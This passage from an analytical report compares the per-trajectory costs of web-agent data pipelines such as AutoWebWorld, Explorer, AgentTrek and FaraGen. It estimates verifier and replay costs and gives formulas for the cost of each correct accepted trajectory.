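The cost could also be higher than $1, because it is unclear whether that figure includes failed attempts. If $1 is the price of one attempt, an accepted run on a ClueWeb22 site costs up to $2.33 (1 / 0.43), and an accepted flight search without Browserbase costs up to $33. These are upper limits because a run that stops early uses fewer tokens. The table also doesn't list the cost of the browsers or Browserbase's fees.

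### What is in AutoWebWorld's four cents

Wu and colleagues report $0.04 per trajectory for AutoWebWorld, which is their total bill divided by the 11,663 trajectories that passed replay.

| Stage | Cost | Share of the bill | Per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the FSMs | $57.10 | 13% | 0.5 cents |
| Building the websites | $52.26 | 12% | 0.4 cents |
| Writing the instructions | $65.84 | 15% | 0.6 cents |
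| Writing the reasoning for each step | $272.17 | 61% | 2.3 cents |
| Total | $447.37 | 100% | 3.8 cents |

AutoWebWorld's cost breakdown doesn't include verification by the replay filter, which is supposed to replace costly judges. It also omits human labour and the pictures the pipeline generates for every item on its sites.

The largest expense is the written reasoning, which has no bearing on whether a trajectory is correct. Without it, the total would be $175.20, or 1.5 cents per trajectory. The training reward doesn't compare the model's reasoning with the recorded text, so that text could have helped only if it was part of the model's input.

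The cost per trajectory depends even more on which trajectories are counted. Wu and colleagues kept only 1,215 for training after removing near-duplicates, and dividing the same total by that number gives $0.37 each. Much of this cost was avoidable, because they also paid for instructions and reasoning for the near-duplicates. If instructions and reasoning cost the same for every trajectory, selecting the 1,215 before paying for either would have cut the total to roughly $145, or $0.12 each.

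### Why the published prices are hard to compare

AutoWebWorld reports a cost of $0.04 per trajectory, compared with $0.15 for Explorer, $0.55 for AgentTrek, $0.80 for Mind2Web and $1.00 for Fara. Each figure covers a whole pipeline, and what is counted differs between pipelines.

In Explorer (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o proposes a vague task from a site's homepage, makes it more specific after every action, and finally writes a description of what it has done. A separate GPT-4o call judges the run from its screenshots and the text of the last page. *Explorer* reports that this judge accepted 94,000 of 175,000 attempts, at a cost of $0.15 per attempt, or $0.28 per accepted run. Wu and colleagues list the 94,000 accepted runs alongside the $0.15 cost per attempt.

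AgentTrek's $0.55 does include failures. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTrek*, collect tutorials from the web and have an agent follow them on live sites. They call this "guided replay", but the agent chooses its own actions and doesn't re-execute a recording. Per thousand attempts, the agent costs $215.36 and the judge $3.10. Preparing a thousand tutorials costs another $0.89, and 27.5% of them concern websites. With 39.9% of attempts accepted, a thousand accepted runs cost

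0.886 / 0.275 + (215.36 + 3.10) / 0.399 ≈ $551

AgentTrek's judge costs less than one cent of the 55, partly because it reads the agent's actions and reasoning but no screenshots. Its instructions are very lenient. A run can pass even if the agent forgot to save its changes, did only one of two subtasks, or wrote a review without posting it. More than eight correct actions can also be enough. An agent that chose the right shirt but never ordered it might well pass, so a "verified" label from AgentTrek is weaker evidence that the task was completed than one from FaraGen.

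Pahuja and colleagues put the price of Mind2Web's human demonstrations at $0.85 rather than $0.80. At either price, a human demonstration cost less than the $1 for a FaraGen trajectory.

| Pipeline | Price in the AutoWebWorld comparison | What the price covers | Price per accepted run, including failures | Judge's part of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | $0.15 | one attempt | $0.28 | not itemised |
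| AgentTrek | $0.55 | one accepted run, including failures | $0.55 | $0.008 |
| FaraGen | $1.00 | one 19-step run, perhaps without failures | probably more than $1.00 at that length | at least $0.05 |
| AutoWebWorld | $0.04 | one path that passed replay | $0.04 | no line for replay |

Wu and colleagues argue that external verifiers make data collection expensive. That may be true of human annotators, but LLM judges account for only about 1% of the cost in AgentTrek and about 5% in FaraGen. AutoWebWorld is cheap mainly because it finds paths with a search program instead of an agent, which avoids paying for model calls to choose 22 actions in a row and for attempts that fail partway through.

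The gap also narrows when both datasets are counted by distinct task. Explorer's accepted runs have 81,000 unique descriptions, at a cost of about $0.32 each, close to AutoWebWorld's $0.37. This understates Explorer's cost per distinct task, because two descriptions of the same task in different words count as unique. Explorer's cost rises to $0.88 per run if only the roughly 30,000 runs used in training are counted. But its researchers left out most of the others to save computing time, and those runs may still be useful.

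### The price of a verdict

AutoWebWorld's reported cost omits replay, which has to be estimated. Explorer's data collection took 50 hours on 60 parallel processes, or about a minute per attempt and eight seconds per step, including waiting for GPT-4o. At that speed, a 22-step replay takes about three minutes. If a browser costs an assumed $0.10 per hour, each replay costs half a cent, and replaying all 11,663 trajectories costs $57. The real figure is probably lower because a replay doesn't wait for a model, though replaying the rejected candidates would add something. Omitting replay therefore changes AutoWebWorld's total cost very little.

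The Universal Verifier is at the other end of the range. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it makes 65 model calls: one for each screenshot, ten to examine the selected screenshots and eight for everything else. Rosset and colleagues publish no token counts or prices. If an average call reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500, at an assumed $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the verdict costs

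65 × (5,000 × $2 + 500 × $10) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.98

That would nearly double the price of a FaraGen trajectory. The estimate is sensitive to the token counts, but it is consistent with measured costs for other thorough verifiers. Judging a desktop task in OSWorld-Pro cost $0.82, and Sauron cost about $3 per run.

Rosset and colleagues note that a smaller model can rate the 47 screenshots. If that model costs a fifth as much, the estimate falls to $0.41. Shorter runs also cost less because they need fewer calls. A run with 22 screenshots needs about 40 if the verifier still examines ten of them closely.

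Human verdicts probably cost more, but no measured time per verdict is available for any of these four pipelines. If a person takes five minutes and earns $20 an hour, one verdict costs $1.67, and having two people judge each run costs $3.33 per run.

### Cost per correct trajectory

A cheap verdict can still be expensive if it throws away good runs. Let g be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of verifying it, s the share of attempts that succeed and r the false rejection rate. The developer pays g + v for every attempt but gets a correct, accepted trajectory from only s(1 − r) of them, so

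cost per correct accepted trajectory = (g + v) / (s(1 − r))

People checked 100 of Explorer's runs and found that 44 had succeeded. The judge had accepted 39 of those 44. Each attempt costs $0.15, including the judge, so a correct accepted trajectory costs $0.15 / 0.39, or $0.38. That is more than the $0.28 per accepted run because the judge also accepted 14 failures.

Nobody has measured how many of AutoWebWorld's accepted trajectories are correct. Even if only one in ten were correct, each correct trajectory, counting near-duplicates, would cost about as much as one of Explorer's. Price is therefore a weak objection to replay. The stronger objection is that the developer wouldn't know which trajectories were correct.

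Suppose an attempt at the shirt task costs $0.50 and 30% of attempts succeed. For the two judges, the table uses the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their 140 runs. The costs are assumed, as are the end-state check's error rates of 10% false rejections and 2% false acceptances.

| Verifier | Cost per verdict | Cost per correct accepted run | Failures accepted per 100 correct runs |
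|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept everything | $0 | $1.67 | 233 |
| WebJudge | $0.05 | $2.74 | 77 |
| Universal Verifier | $1.00 | $7.35 | 3 |
| End-state check, already written | $0.01 | $1.89 | 5 |

Accepting every run is the cheapest option under this formula, but the formula omits the damage done by failed runs that enter the training set. If each failed run does h dollars of damage, the Universal Verifier is a better buy than WebJudge once h exceeds about $6.30. Nobody has published a value for h, which probably depends on the kind of training and on whether the failures share a pattern that the model can learn.

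In the same example, if free programs could discard half of the failed runs without losing any correct ones, the Universal Verifier would judge only 65% of the attempts, and its cost per correct run would drop from $7.35 to $5.64. With WebJudge at five cents a verdict, the same filters would save less than ten cents per correct run.

Rejecting valid runs by mistake can cost much more than checking them. If one step in a hundred fails on replay, a replay filter rejects 20% of valid 22-step runs. For runs that cost $1 per success to collect, this raises the cost to $1.25. The extra 25 cents is fifty times the estimated cost of the browser time.

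The success rate usually has the largest effect on the price of an accepted run, though. In a test on 400 tasks, Xu and colleagues found that an agent succeeded on 52% with a tutorial and about 16% without one. If both kinds of attempt cost the same, tutorials cut the price of an accepted run from $1.38 to $0.42, which saves far more than a free judge could. A stronger model can raise the success rate and still make accepted runs more expensive. When Awadallah and colleagues changed the WebSurfer from o4-mini to o3, the success rate on WebVoyager tasks rose from 37% to 45%. By their cost table, the change adds $0.20 per attempt, so the price of an accepted run rises from $1.59 to $1.76. The stronger model may still be worth using if it completes tasks that the weaker one can't.

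### Spreading the cost of a site or a check

Some costs are the same whether a developer collects ten runs or ten thousand. If F is the cost of building a site, a check or a judge, and n is the number of attempts that use it, the formula becomes

cost per correct accepted trajectory = (F/n + g + v) / (s(1 − r))

AutoWebWorld's cost per trajectory depends on how many trajectories each site produces. The FSM and website for its GitHub clone cost $6.23, or 0.4 cents for each of 1,685 trajectories. The Facebook clone was cheaper to build, at $3.54, but it produced only 36 trajectories, so the building cost was almost ten cents each. Including instructions and reasoning, a GitHub trajectory costs 2.7 cents and a Facebook one 18.5 cents. Generating more trajectories on the same site lowers this average, even if the new ones are near-duplicates that nobody trains on. Building the sites cost nine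 cents per distinct trajectory.

The cost of a check written for a single task can be spread only over attempts at that task. Suppose the end-state check for the shirt order costs $5 to write and test. In a benchmark or in reinforcement learning, agents may attempt the same task 1,000 times, so the check adds half a cent per attempt and a correct run costs $1.91. A developer who wants one or two good examples of each task for imitation learning might make only four attempts. The check then adds $1.25 per attempt, and a correct run costs $6.52, not much less than with the Universal Verifier. The cost per task falls when checks share parts, as OpenComputer's do when many tasks use the same inspection endpoints.

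General-purpose judges need no new code for each task, but they still cost money to develop. An expert spent three weeks designing the Universal Verifier, which comes to $12,000 at an assumed $100 an hour and 40 hours a week. That is 12 cents per run over 100,000 runs, or $86 per run over the 140 in the internal test set. Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent design a verifier from the same principles. In roughly a day, the agent reached about 70% of the expert's result, measured by kappa. Developers with only a few hundred runs to judge can avoid most of the development cost by using the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft has released as open source.
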